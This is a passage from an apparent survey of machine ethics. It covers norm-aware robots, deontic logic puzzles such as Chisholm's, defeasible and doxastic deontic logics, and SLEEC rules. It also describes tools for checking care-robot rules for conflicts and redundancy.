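Some norms are too vague for such formulas. People expect a robot to keep a suitable distance during a conversation but have no exact figure in mind. Fuzzy logic handles this by allowing degrees of truth, so that two metres might count as a "low" distance to degree 0.8 and a "medium" one to degree 0.2. *SONAR* (Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) combines fuzzy rules with a BDI agent and a language model in an architecture meant to work on any robot.

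SONAR uses fuzzy rules to give a social meaning to what the sensors detect. A medium distance, for instance, suggests a social situation rather than a personal or public one. Obligations and prohibitions then create or block goals. The robot must greet a person at a social distance whom it has not yet greeted, and it must not start a topic before the greeting. Further rules make it lower its voice in a personal situation and, if the person puts on a captain's hat, take the role of a subordinate, salute and say "Sir". The language model DialoGPT generates replies.

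In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology talked to Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each had two conversations of up to ten minutes, one with SONAR's rules switched on and one with them switched off, in random order. Participants found the robot more enjoyable and trusted it more when the rules were on. However, the same rules made the robot look where the participant was looking, use the participant's name and start conversations about objects in the room, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of following norms from the effect of being livelier.

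SONAR can also adapt, though Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested this only in computer simulations. Once the robot has enough observations, it adjusts what "medium distance" means by moving the middle of the range towards the average distance it has observed and matching the range's width to the spread of those distances. Its obligations and prohibitions stay the same. This kind of learning captures what people do but not what they demand of each other. In a crowded hospital corridor, where people stand close together because they have no choice, the robot could learn that standing close is polite.

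*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) is about norms that one person states and later revises. In one example, Karli tells an AI agent, "Do not share my medical records." After her wedding, she adds that the agent may tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. These are not norms in Malle, Bello and Scheutz's sense because no community follows them, although most communities have a norm of respecting such wishes.

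The agent stores each of Karli's statements with its context, the behaviour it covers and the time she made it. Before sharing anything, it tries to prove that Karli considers this permissible, and if it finds no proof, it treats the sharing as forbidden. (For harmless acts such as walking, a designer can reverse this default.) A permission overrides a prohibition only if it is more recent and no broader. Karli's permission about prescriptions meets both conditions, so it creates an exception to the prohibition. If she had given the permission first, the later and broader prohibition would have cancelled it. When the prohibition is narrower than the permission, or the two overlap only in part, the prohibition applies wherever they overlap, regardless of which came first. If Karli allows the agent to share her records but tells it not to upset her husband, it may share them except where that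 would upset him. Olson and colleagues prove that under these rules the agent never infers that the same behaviour in the same context is both permissible and impermissible.

They tested the rules on SocialBot, a dialogue program that runs in Microsoft Teams and has no robot body. In all 1,536 artificial dialogues, its answers matched labels the researchers had written themselves. The test therefore shows that the program applies their rules, but not that users would agree with the results. In one dialogue, Plato forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then permits it to share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot refuses to answer. Plato may well have meant to make an exception for juice, but the rules treat this as a partial overlap because his permission is not limited to Socrates. If he did mean that, the refusal is a mistake, but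 a safer one than sharing private information against his wishes.

The tests covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences, and the method cannot weigh one person's norms against another's. It also turns obligations into permissions. "You must share my health conditions with my children" allows the agent to share them but gives it no reason to do so. If a care robot treated "you must call for help if I fall" the same way, it could either call for help or continue what it was doing. SONAR avoids this problem because its obligations can create goals.

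### When may a robot break a norm?

Jackson's robot, SONAR and SocialBot cannot decide that following a norm would do too much harm. If someone collapsed in the washroom and a colleague in the corridor sent Jackson's robot in to report who was there, the robot would refuse, because its planner accepts only plans that satisfy every norm at every step. SONAR's prohibitions block actions in a similar way, and SocialBot changes its verdict about Karli's records only when she says something new or the facts of the conversation change. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad cite a proposal that a norm-aware agent should be able to violate norms deliberately.

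Designers should write an exception for medical emergencies, but they will not foresee every case. Alternatively, the robot could weigh its norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz in which a robot with incompatible norms obeys as many as it can and minimises the total penalty for its violations. The penalty is larger for breaking a stronger norm or for breaking one for longer. With suitable weights, the washroom robot would take the picture, because that takes a moment, while leaving someone without help lasts until somebody comes.

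The weights are the weak point. Malle and colleagues would estimate them from evidence such as how many people comply with a norm and how angrily they react to violations. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary situations, in which people would be outraged by a camera in a washroom, so the weights may not suit an emergency, such as when someone has collapsed there.

*Feats without Heroes* (2016), an article from Tufts University, defends the use of norms in emergencies because a robot often lacks the time and information to calculate consequences. It argues that competing norms can be ranked or weighted, but leaves the ranking itself to wider debate. In one case, a child runs in front of a car, and a road-repair robot could save her by putting itself in the way. A human worker who did that would be a hero, but the article suggests that the act could be routine for a robot, which has no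 family and no fear of death. That seems right about the risk to the robot, but a machine solid enough to stop a car might also injure the car's occupants.

Another case is a variant of Scheutz and Malle's dilemma, in which a patient is in pain and a robot may not give her a drug without permission. In this version, a resident wants her painkiller a few hours early, but the physician who must consent has left for two hours because of a family emergency. Before leaving, the physician told the robot that an early dose would do no harm, but did not authorise the robot or the nurse on duty to give one.

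This looks like a strong case for breaking the rule, since the physician has already ruled out the danger that the rule most obviously guards against. But the nurse may not give the drug either. If the robot gave it, it would be exercising more discretion than the nurse is allowed, even though the nurse is probably better at telling whether the pain has a new and dangerous cause. *Feats without Heroes* also distinguishes obligations to perform an action from obligations to uphold a state. Keeping the resident out of extreme distress is an obligation to uphold a state, so the robot can work towards it by comforting her, fetching the nurse and trying to reach another physician. It should exhaust these options before it considers breaking the rule. If none of them works, the case for giving the drug becomes stronger, but it then depends on the robot's judgement that her pain is what it appears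 to be.

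## Writing obligations in formal logic

If the robot gives the resident her painkiller without authorisation, it acquires a duty to tell the physician what it gave her and when. People draw this conclusion without noticing, but the best-known logic of obligation cannot express it satisfactorily, and logicians have been proposing repairs since the 1960s.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

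Deontic logic adds an operator, O, to ordinary logic. If c stands for "the robot calls for help", O c means that the robot ought to call. Permission (P) and prohibition (F) can then be shorthand for formulas with O:

- P c = ¬O¬c. The robot may call if it has no obligation not to.
- F c = O¬c. The robot must not call if it has an obligation not to.

One could equally start from permission and define O c as ¬P¬c, or start from prohibition and define it as F¬c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme as far back as William of Ockham. The scheme classifies every act as obligatory, forbidden or optional, but it cannot express that an optional act matters. For example, a nurse may be free to go home at the end of her shift, but staying can matter a great deal to a frightened patient.

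Standard deontic logic (SDL) consists of ordinary propositional logic together with three principles about O:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be the case, then so ought q.
- D: O p → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves p, then O p.

SDL has no principle that O p implies p, since people and robots break their duties. Logicians usually explain O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable if everyone in it does what they ought to do. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and P p is true if p holds in at least one. D follows from the assumption that there is always an acceptable world.

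If a robot ought to post a letter, SDL implies that it also ought to post the letter or burn it, because every world in which it posts the letter is also one in which it posts or burns it. This consequence has bothered people since 1941. It means that a robot that burned the letter would fulfill an obligation, even though it failed to post the letter.

### Chisholm's puzzle

A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as the duty to tell the physician, takes effect when another duty has been broken. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic (SDL) mishandles such obligations. In a robot version of his puzzle, b means that the robot brings Ada her evening tablet, and r means that it reports a missed tablet to the nurse.

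1. O b. The robot ought to bring the tablet.
2. O(b → ¬r). It ought to be that if the robot brings the tablet, it does not report a missed one.
3. ¬b → O r. If it does not bring the tablet, it ought to report this.
4. ¬b. It does not bring the tablet.
5. O¬r, from lines 1 and 2 by K.
6. O r, from lines 3 and 4.
7. ¬O¬r, from line 6 by D.

Line 7 contradicts line 5, although lines 1 to 4 describe nothing stranger than a robot that forgot a tablet.

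Writing the two conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬b → r), it already follows from line 1. In every acceptable world the robot brings the tablet, so any statement that begins "if it does not" is true there, whether it continues "it reports this" or "it locks Ada in her room". The robot also still has the obligation not to report (line 5), and the nurse never hears about the tablet. If line 2 instead becomes b → O¬r, it follows from line 4. The robot now ought to report, but SDL combines this with line 1 into O(b ∧ r), an obligation to bring the tablet and report that it is missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls such results the pragmatic oddity.

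Giving up D does not help much. The robot would still be obliged both to report and not to report, and in SDL without D, such a conflict makes everything obligatory.

### The Hyper prover and two hospital robots

A theorem prover can find these faults automatically. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) translated SDL into a description logic, a language for defining concepts and their relations, and passed the result to an existing prover called Hyper. They tested a version of Chisholm's puzzle about a thief who ought to be punished. Hyper proved that the formalization with mixed conditionals was inconsistent. It can also test whether a rule is redundant. If replacing the rule with its negation makes the set inconsistent, the rule already followed from the others. This test found a redundant rule in each of the two rewritten formalizations. These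 two checks are probably the most useful thing SDL offers someone maintaining hundreds of norms.

The same approach can test whether a code of ethics leads to a desired outcome. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) used a 2006 example with two hospital robots. One can end a patient's life support, and the other can delay her pain medication. They ranked the four combinations of actions, with neither robot doing harm as the best, and compared four codes. A code that only obliges the second robot not to delay the medication does not guarantee the best outcome, since the first may still end life support. Hyper proved that the best outcome follows only from the code that also obliges the first robot not to end life support. This took Hyper 2.596 seconds, compared with 2.548 for Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics. According to the 2014 paper,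 Hyper spent 0.048 seconds on the proof itself and the rest on translation.

Furbach and colleagues conclude that the code ensures the best outcome, which is more than they proved. They used Hyper to show that the best outcome occurs in every acceptable world, which means that it *ought* to occur. Since O p does not imply p, it will occur only if the robots obey the code. The proof also depends on the ranking of outcomes, which the researchers supplied.

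### Conditional obligation

Many repairs of SDL treat a conditional obligation as a single unit. O(r | ¬b) means that, given that the robot does not bring the tablet, it ought to report this. Logicians call the operator dyadic because it takes two statements. On an account from 1969, O(q | p) is true if, among the worlds where p holds, q holds in all the best ones. In the best worlds overall, Ada gets her tablet and there is nothing to report. Among the worlds where she doesn't get it, the best are those where the robot reports this. The two duties no longer contradict each other because they concern different sets of worlds.

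The robot now has no instruction. It knows that Ada has not had her tablet and that O(r | ¬b), but it cannot conclude O r, because what is best after a failure may not be best overall. Factual detachment, a rule that derives O q from p and O(q | p), would let it conclude O r. But deontic detachment, which derives O q from O p and O(q | p), seems just as reasonable. For example, if the robot ought to bring the tablet, and ought not to report a missed one if it does, then it ought not to report one. Adopting both rules brings back the original contradiction.

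A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the fact is settled. At ten past eight the robot could still fetch the tablet, so it has no duty to report yet. When it is too late for a safe dose, the failure is settled and the duty takes effect. A robot also should not be able to acquire duties by planning to break other ones, and the restriction prevents this. In an example from 1984, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Without the restriction, the fact that he is going to kill her would give him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still choose not to kill her.

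José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a more elaborate repair in 2002, with separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. The robot's ideal obligation is to bring the tablet and report nothing, but its actual obligation is to report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind should guide action. An engineer could program the robot to plan by its actual obligations and log breaches of its ideal ones, though that would not answer the philosophical question.

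### Rules, exceptions and second-best duties

Defeasible deontic logic, which comes from legal reasoning, uses a procedure for applying rules instead of comparing worlds. A theory in this logic has three parts: facts, rules, and a priority relation (>) that shows which of two rules is stronger. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses this logic to encode laws for robots, distinguishes two main types of rule. The conclusion of a strict rule (→) always follows when its conditions hold. For example, if Ada is unconscious, she is not responsive. The conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) follows unless a stronger applicable rule conflicts with it. A label on the arrow shows whether the rule creates an obligation or a permission.

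The logic also has a compensation operator, ⊗. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), a rule with the conclusion *a* ⊗ *b* makes *a* obligatory, and makes *b* obligatory if the agent does not do *a*. The paper uses this operator to formalise an Australian credit law. One rule forbids credit activities and requires anyone who engages in them to pay a civil penalty of 2,000 units, while a stronger rule permits these activities to licence holders.

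Ada's robot might have three rules:

- r1: `DoseDue ⇒_O Bring ⊗ Report`. When a dose is due, bring it; failing that, report it.
- r2: `Asleep ⇒_O ¬Enter`. Do not enter the bedroom while Ada is asleep.
- r3: `Asleep, DoseDue ⇒_P Enter`. The robot may enter if she is asleep and a dose is due.

The priority is r3 > r2. The facts are that a dose is due, Ada is asleep, and the robot has not brought the tablet. To prove an obligation, the program needs an applicable rule for it, and a stronger applicable rule on the same side for every applicable rule against it. The conclusions come out as follows:

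1. Rules r2 and r3 both apply, and r3 is stronger. The robot may enter the bedroom, and the program cannot derive a prohibition on entering.
2. Rule r1 applies and nothing opposes it. The robot ought to bring the tablet.
3. The robot has not brought the tablet, so the second part of r1 takes effect. It ought to report this.

Chisholm's contradiction does not arise. His second line would become the rule `Bring ⇒_O ¬Report`, which applies only if the facts include that the robot brought the tablet; an obligation to bring it is not enough. The robot is obliged to bring the tablet and also obliged to report it missing, but in this logic an obligation concerns a single statement, so the program cannot combine the two into an obligation to do both. This makes the pragmatic oddity impossible to express but does not quite solve it.

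The program also contains no information about Ada's home. If a designer reversed the priority, the robot would have obligations to bring the tablet and to stay out of the bedroom, but the program would report no conflict because its rules don't include the fact that Ada takes her tablets in bed.

The compensation operator affects what counts as obeying a rule. Governatori and colleagues describe a contract under which a customer must pay within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who pays late with 10% interest has broken two clauses if the clauses are separate rules, but none if they form a single chain. This seems right for a contract, since the seller gets compensation. In Ada's case it would be a bad way to judge the robot, because a machine that never brought a tablet but reported every omission would count as having broken no rules.

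### Two kinds of permission, and dilemmas

If the designer deletes the priority r3 > r2, the program can no longer prove that the robot may enter the bedroom, but r3 still prevents it from proving that the robot must stay out. Entering is then *weakly* permitted, meaning only that the program cannot derive a prohibition. With the priority in place, entering is *strongly* permitted, because an explicit norm allows it.

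A robot that acts on weak permissions may do anything its designers forgot to forbid. Olson's SocialBot, by contrast, shared nothing without a strong permission.

Obligations can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has promised to meet someone for lunch and whose child starts to choke. Helping the child plainly comes first. A dilemma is a conflict in which neither obligation overrides the other, as may happen when someone has promised one friend to attend a meeting and another to stay away. SDL excludes both cases because D does not allow conflicting obligations.

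Defeasible deontic logic settles the first kind of case by ranking one rule above the other. If two rules of equal rank conflict, one requiring the robot to call an ambulance and one requiring it not to, the program derives neither obligation, and both courses are weakly permitted. Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic never makes an act both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the priorities are not circular and the given facts do not conflict. This keeps contradictions out of the software but misdescribes the dilemma, because the robot had two conflicting duties about the call and the program derives none.

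### Defaults and uncertain beliefs

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) handle conflicts between norms by treating each norm as a default, which applies when its condition holds and no exception follows from what the agent knows. In one example, taken from Plato, people ought to return what they have borrowed, but not a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Each line of a proof lists what must and must not follow from the premises, so a reader can check there whether an exception has arisen.

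Conflicting defaults can support several different sets of conclusions, and Piazza and Sabatini accept any conclusion that appears in at least one set. They call this stance credulous, and argue that a sceptical reasoner would discard too many viable obligations. In the case of the woman on the floor, with two unranked defaults, one set would contain a duty to call and the other a duty not to. The robot would recognise both duties, which reflects the situation more faithfully than recognising neither, but it would still have to choose between them.

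*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy the stated rules. It represents obligations as named constraints, with separate rules for when each one applies. In one example, a borrower has to return a car before noon, but the duty can lapse if the car is wrecked or the borrower falls ill.

These methods require knowledge of which facts hold. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) lets norms depend on what an agent believes or cannot rule out. In its example, an emergency vehicle comes up behind an autonomous car. The car ought to move right to let it pass (weight 1), but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2), and it cannot tell whether one is. The method assumes the worst case compatible with the car's beliefs. Moving might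 violate the norm of weight 2, while staying certainly violates the norm of weight 1, so the car stays, even though moving would be better if there is no cyclist.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that this gap closes if the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. They rewrite the norms so that the car must move right only if it can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot. The car that stays where it is then breaks no norm. This is a reasonable way to write instructions for a machine, but the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car. Beliefs in this logic also have no degrees, so a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist counts the same as an even chance if the car cannot rule it out.

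### Speed, and who sets the priorities

Governatori and colleagues report that their logic has linear complexity, so doubling the size of a theory roughly doubles the computing time. Engesser and Ciabattoni show that even without beliefs, checking whether a set of their norms and facts can hold together is NP-complete, so hard cases may take far longer as the set grows. They conjecture that beliefs make the problem harder. They can translate the choice of action into a standard optimisation problem, for which good solvers exist, when the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs. They have not yet implemented the translation, so there are no timings. A delay of two and a half seconds, as with Hyper, would not matter to an engineer checking a code of ethics in an office, but a car with an ambulance behind it would lose useful time.

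Both logics are simple, but an obligation in either can concern only a single statement. Neither can express a duty to tell the nurse or the daughter, whichever the robot reaches first, without a new term for it. An advantage of this restriction is that nobody can derive a duty to post a letter or burn it from a duty to post it. Researchers who need more expressive power use languages such as the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which covers knowledge and intention, or frameworks such as LogiKEy, which runs many deontic logics inside one general prover.

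For a home robot with a few dozen norms, speed probably matters less than the priorities among them. Sometimes these come from law, such as the principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, but often somebody has to make them up. Governatori and colleagues give the example of an employer who may favour women or disabled people in hiring but cannot do both for one post. They rank a disabled man above a non-disabled woman because they assume disability is the more serious disadvantage in that case. Many people would dispute this ranking, and the algorithm would run equally well with the order reversed.

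Numerical weights raise the same problem. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave the weights open, to be set according to "the desired priorities", and in the example the car stays put because a cyclist counts for 2 and an emergency vehicle for 1. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* describes an even broader choice between a "social" agent, whose obligations override its beliefs and intentions, and a "deviant" one, whose intentions override its beliefs and obligations.

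In the case of the woman on the kitchen floor, someone has to decide whether the rule about calling for help is stronger than the rule about respecting a refusal. Her doctor, her daughter and the manufacturer's lawyers might each decide differently, and she might disagree with all of them. The priority relation records which rule is stronger, but not who decided this or why.

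## Turning principles into rules that can be checked

Researchers who work with SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules try to record the reasons behind them. A SLEEC rule is a requirement of the form "when this happens, do that, unless an exception applies". Its writers link it to a principle such as privacy or autonomy, so that a nurse or a lawyer can later ask whether the rule adequately reflects that principle.

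Calinescu and colleagues divide the work into five stages. Engineers list what the robot can perceive and do, a mixed group of people writes the rules, programs check the rules for faults, engineers build the rules into the robot, and another program verifies that the design follows them. A team can return to an earlier stage when it gets stuck. If the team still cannot complete a stage, it cancels the robot. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good result because it prevents the release of a robot that would have violated people's norms.

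### From autonomy to assent

The ALMI home-care robot has two tasks: helping with a pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire. Its developers chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The developers describe the robot's abilities as *events*, which happen at a moment (`HumanOnFloor`, `CallEmergencySupport`), and *measures*, which are values the robot can look up (`userOccupied`, `humanAssents`).

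A robot's abilities affect which norms apply to it, and those norms can require new abilities. A camera that can spot a fall can also film a visitor, so privacy becomes relevant. A robot that can tell when someone is unwell has a duty of care, so it needs a way to fetch help. ALMI gained some of its abilities this way, including checking whether the user is busy before reminding her about a meal.

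The group that writes the rules should include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. For each principle, they look for a *proxy*, something more concrete that can stand in for it and that the robot can detect or do. For autonomy, the steps are:

1. The principle is that people should make their own decisions.
2. The proxy is the user's assent to an emergency call.
3. The robot's speech recognition sets `humanAssents` to true or false.
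4. The rule is that the robot calls for help when someone is on the floor, unless she does not assent.

Much of what autonomy means is lost between steps 1 and 2. ALMI's intended user has a mild cognitive impairment, and she may also have hit her head. Her "no" might express a settled wish, confusion, or the reluctance to be a burden that keeps some people from pressing their alarm pendants. The measure has only two values, so "let me try to get up first" has to count as one or the other. But the substitution of assent for autonomy is at least visible, so a lawyer who thinks assent is the wrong test can point to step 2 and propose a different one. That would be much harder if the test were hidden in the robot's code.

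### Three rules and two faults

With some of the names shortened, three of ALMI's rules are:

- **R1:** when `MealTime` then `InformUser` within 10 min, unless `userOccupied` then `RemindLater`
- **R2:** when `SmokeAlarm` then `Call` within 2 min
- **R3:** when `HumanOnFloor` then `Call` within 4 min, unless not `humanAssents` then not `Call` within 4 min

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the language in detail. The team developed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred "unless" to a programmer's "if-then-else" because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. A ban must have a time limit, because without one a single trigger would disable the action for good. The word "otherwise" introduces a fallback for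 when the robot misses a deadline. For example, a firefighting drone that starts filming near a person must sound an alarm within two seconds; otherwise, it must fly home.

R2 and R3 can conflict, which is easy to miss when reading them together. Suppose the woman falls at noon and refuses an ambulance. Under R3, the robot must not call before 12:04. (This follows the four-minute ban in Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules, though their text gives three minutes.) At 12:01 the pan catches fire and the smoke alarm goes off, so under R2 the robot must call by 12:03. The ban is still in force then, so the robot will break one of the rules whatever it does.

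The same happens with any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall. If the alarm goes off at 12:03, the robot has until 12:05 to call and can obey both rules by calling between 12:04 and 12:05, although the fire goes unreported until then.

The other fault is that R3 treats silence as a refusal, which leaves an unconscious person without help. She cannot assent, so the exception applies, and for four minutes the robot must not call. After that the robot may call, but it still has no duty to, because the exception has replaced that duty.

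Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults in one revised rule:

- **R3′:** when `HumanOnFloor` then `Call` within 4 min, unless (not `humanAssents` and `userResponsive`) then not `Call` within 1 min

If she is unconscious, `userResponsive` is false, so the exception fails and the robot must call within four minutes. The robot can check this by asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to judge whether she responded. The fire is no longer a problem either, because the ban now ends at 12:01 and an alarm at any time after the fall leaves the robot at least a minute to call.

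The shorter ban removes the clash with the smoke alarm, but it also cuts the protection of the woman's refusal from four minutes to one, even when nothing is burning. At 12:02 she may still be refusing, and no rule now forbids the robot to call an ambulance. It would be better to keep the longer ban and lift it when there is smoke. Calinescu and colleagues do give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how ALMI applies its rules at runtime, but R3′ as printed does not include that priority. Their description of the runtime check also leaves out the condition about responsiveness, so a programmer who copied it literally would bring back the fault with the unconscious person.

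Even under the revised rules, a robot that delays can end up unable to follow them all. Suppose the smoke alarm goes off at 11:58:30, and the robot has not yet called at noon, when the woman falls and refuses an ambulance. It must then call by 12:00:30 but not before 12:01. A robot can avoid this conflict by always calling as soon as the rules allow, rather than using its full two minutes.

### Checking pairs of rules and whole sets

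By 2024 ALMI had 39 rules, which make 741 pairs, too many to work through by hand. Two programs automate the task.

SLEEC-TK compares rules two at a time. It translates them into tock-CSP, a process algebra for describing processes that run side by side and sometimes have to act together. An event called `tock` marks each unit of time. Each rule becomes a process that imposes no constraints until its trigger occurs. The model checker FDR then explores what the two processes can do together.

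Suppose a tock is one minute and the smoke alarm goes off immediately after the woman has fallen and refused. R3's process then permits no call for four tocks, but R2's permits at most two tocks before the call. After two tocks, R2's process permits only the call and R3's permits only another tock. The two together can do nothing, which reveals the conflict. SLEEC-TK also finds redundant pairs, in which a robot that obeys one rule always obeys the other.

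Some faults involve more than two rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps people dress. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a user who is dressed asks. A second requires it to announce immediately that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the announcement. The first rule is redundant only because of the other two together, so comparing the rules in pairs would not reveal the fault.

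Their program, LEGOS-SLEEC, therefore examines the whole set. It translates the rules into first-order logic and searches for a *history*, a series of timed events and measurements, that meets certain conditions. Here *r* is the rule under examination:

| Fault | The program looks for a history that | The fault exists if it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | obeys every rule and triggers *r* | none |
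| Redundancy | obeys every other rule but breaks *r* | none |
| Over-restriction | obeys every rule and contains a wanted behaviour | none |
| Insufficiency | obeys every rule and contains an unwanted behaviour | one |

Over-restriction leaves the unconscious person without help, because no history that obeys R3 includes the required call for someone who cannot respond. In another example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. If people also want the robot to be able to stay with the user for half an hour, the rules prevent it, because together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

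R3′ can illustrate insufficiency. Suppose a list of unwanted behavior includes the robot calling an ambulance two minutes after a responsive woman has refused one. R3′ allows this, so the program would find such a history and could show it to the people who wrote the rule. When no history exists, the program works back through the proof and highlights the words in the rules that caused the problem. This helps the many people involved who cannot read a logical proof.

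The kind of conflict shown in the table arises whenever *r* applies. LEGOS-SLEEC also looks for conflicts that arise only in particular situations, such as when the smoke alarm precedes the fall. Its method covers only some of these, so the rules may still conflict even if it finds no problems.

Feng and colleagues tried the program on nine systems, including ALMI, a self-driving car and a drone that looks for diseased trees. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams, then met to review and agree on them. The analysis found 62 faults, more than one for every four rules. All eight co-wrote the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who had developed the method. The result is still a strong argument for using such a program, because people with relevant training had missed these faults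 even after discussing the rules together.

### Which "unless" comes first

Readers can also disagree about what a rule with two exceptions means. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, start with the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" implies that she attends if she is not in Rome, but not that she stays away if she is, because she might join remotely. They therefore translate "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, and add ψ → χ if the sentence continues "in which case χ".

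Now take a rule with two exceptions: when C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂. Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the one before it:

- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

On this reading, C₂ makes no difference unless C₁ is also true. But in the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last exception whose condition is true applies, even if the earlier conditions are false.

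One version of the firefighting drone's rules illustrates the difference. The drone must sound an alarm when it starts filming, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case it may film freely. If nobody is nearby and it is 40 °C, the drone has no duty according to Getir Yaman and colleagues, but must sound the alarm according to Troquard and colleagues.

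An unnecessary alarm does little harm, but the choice of reading can matter more. De Sanctis and colleagues use the nested reading for their humanoid robot that coaches diabetic patients. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows him the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

1. If he has done too few repetitions, it encourages him.
2. If it has already encouraged him, it asks what he would like to do.
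3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Suppose he stops early because his knee hurts, and the robot has not encouraged him yet. Condition 1 is true and condition 2 is false, so the robot encourages him to carry on. If he finished all his repetitions before his knee gave way, condition 1 is false and the robot shows him the next exercise. If the last true exception applied instead, the robot would alert the nurse in both cases.

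De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately because they want the robot to respond proportionately and to distinguish a lack of motivation from an injury. They would leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. But a physiotherapist who approved the rule as written would probably expect a hurt knee to stop the session. Preferring "unless" because it reads naturally is risky if people and programs interpret it differently.

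Troquard and colleagues also show that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete. All known methods can take a very long time in the worst cases, but this is unlikely to matter for sets of a few dozen rules.

### From the rules to the robot

A robot can break rules that are free of faults. To look for violations before anyone builds the robot, engineers draw its control software as a diagram of states and transitions in a notation called RoboChart. A program translates the diagram into tock-CSP and compares it with the rules. The comparison with R3 exposed the late emergency call in the faulty ALMI design, with a trace that ends like this:

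`HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients, tock, tock, humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport`

The trace contains five tocks, one more than R3 allows. Once a corrected model passes the check, other programs can generate the robot's code from it, which reduces the risk that a programmer will reintroduce the error by hand.

The trace also points to a simplification in the language. Getir Yaman and colleagues define a measure as a question whose answer is always available immediately. A thermometer can answer almost immediately, but `humanAssents` requires an answer from someone who may be in pain, and any time she takes counts toward the robot's four minutes. The engineers have to add that delay to the model themselves.

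SLEEC@run.time, the system that De Sanctis and colleagues published in April 2026, applies the rules while the robot is running. A monitor converts sensor data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". An enforcer evaluates the rules to work out the robot's duties, and an executor turns these into tasks that override the robot's existing plan. Engineers can replace the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. They also have to specify which duties exclude each other, because the program has no built-in rule that a door cannot be both open and closed.

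The researchers tested their nine rules in 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the system produced the expected duties every time. The robot received each duty an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds, too short for a patient to notice. The enforcer accounted for more than half of the average delay, but evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds on average.

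However, a test program fed simulated conditions directly to the system, such as a tired patient or a room that was too warm, so the experiment did not test perception. The expected duties also came from the nested reading of "unless", so a case in which the robot encouraged a patient with a hurt knee would have counted as correct. The 750 matches show that the software applies the rules as its designers interpret them.

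To test the system on larger rule sets, the researchers generated 110 artificial sets with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule, counting each basic rule and each exception as a clause. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. Sets with about 300 clauses, far more than the 23 in the coaching robot's nine rules, took less than 300 milliseconds.

The much smaller trial on the humanoid robot used only the exercise rule. The prototype cannot yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the minute's rest before the next exercise.

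### Vague words

Some conditions are hard to detect because they have no exact definition. In one commonly used example, a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless she is also "highly distressed", in which case it opens them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic to turn "undressed" and "highly distressed" into numbers, much as SONAR did with conversational distance.

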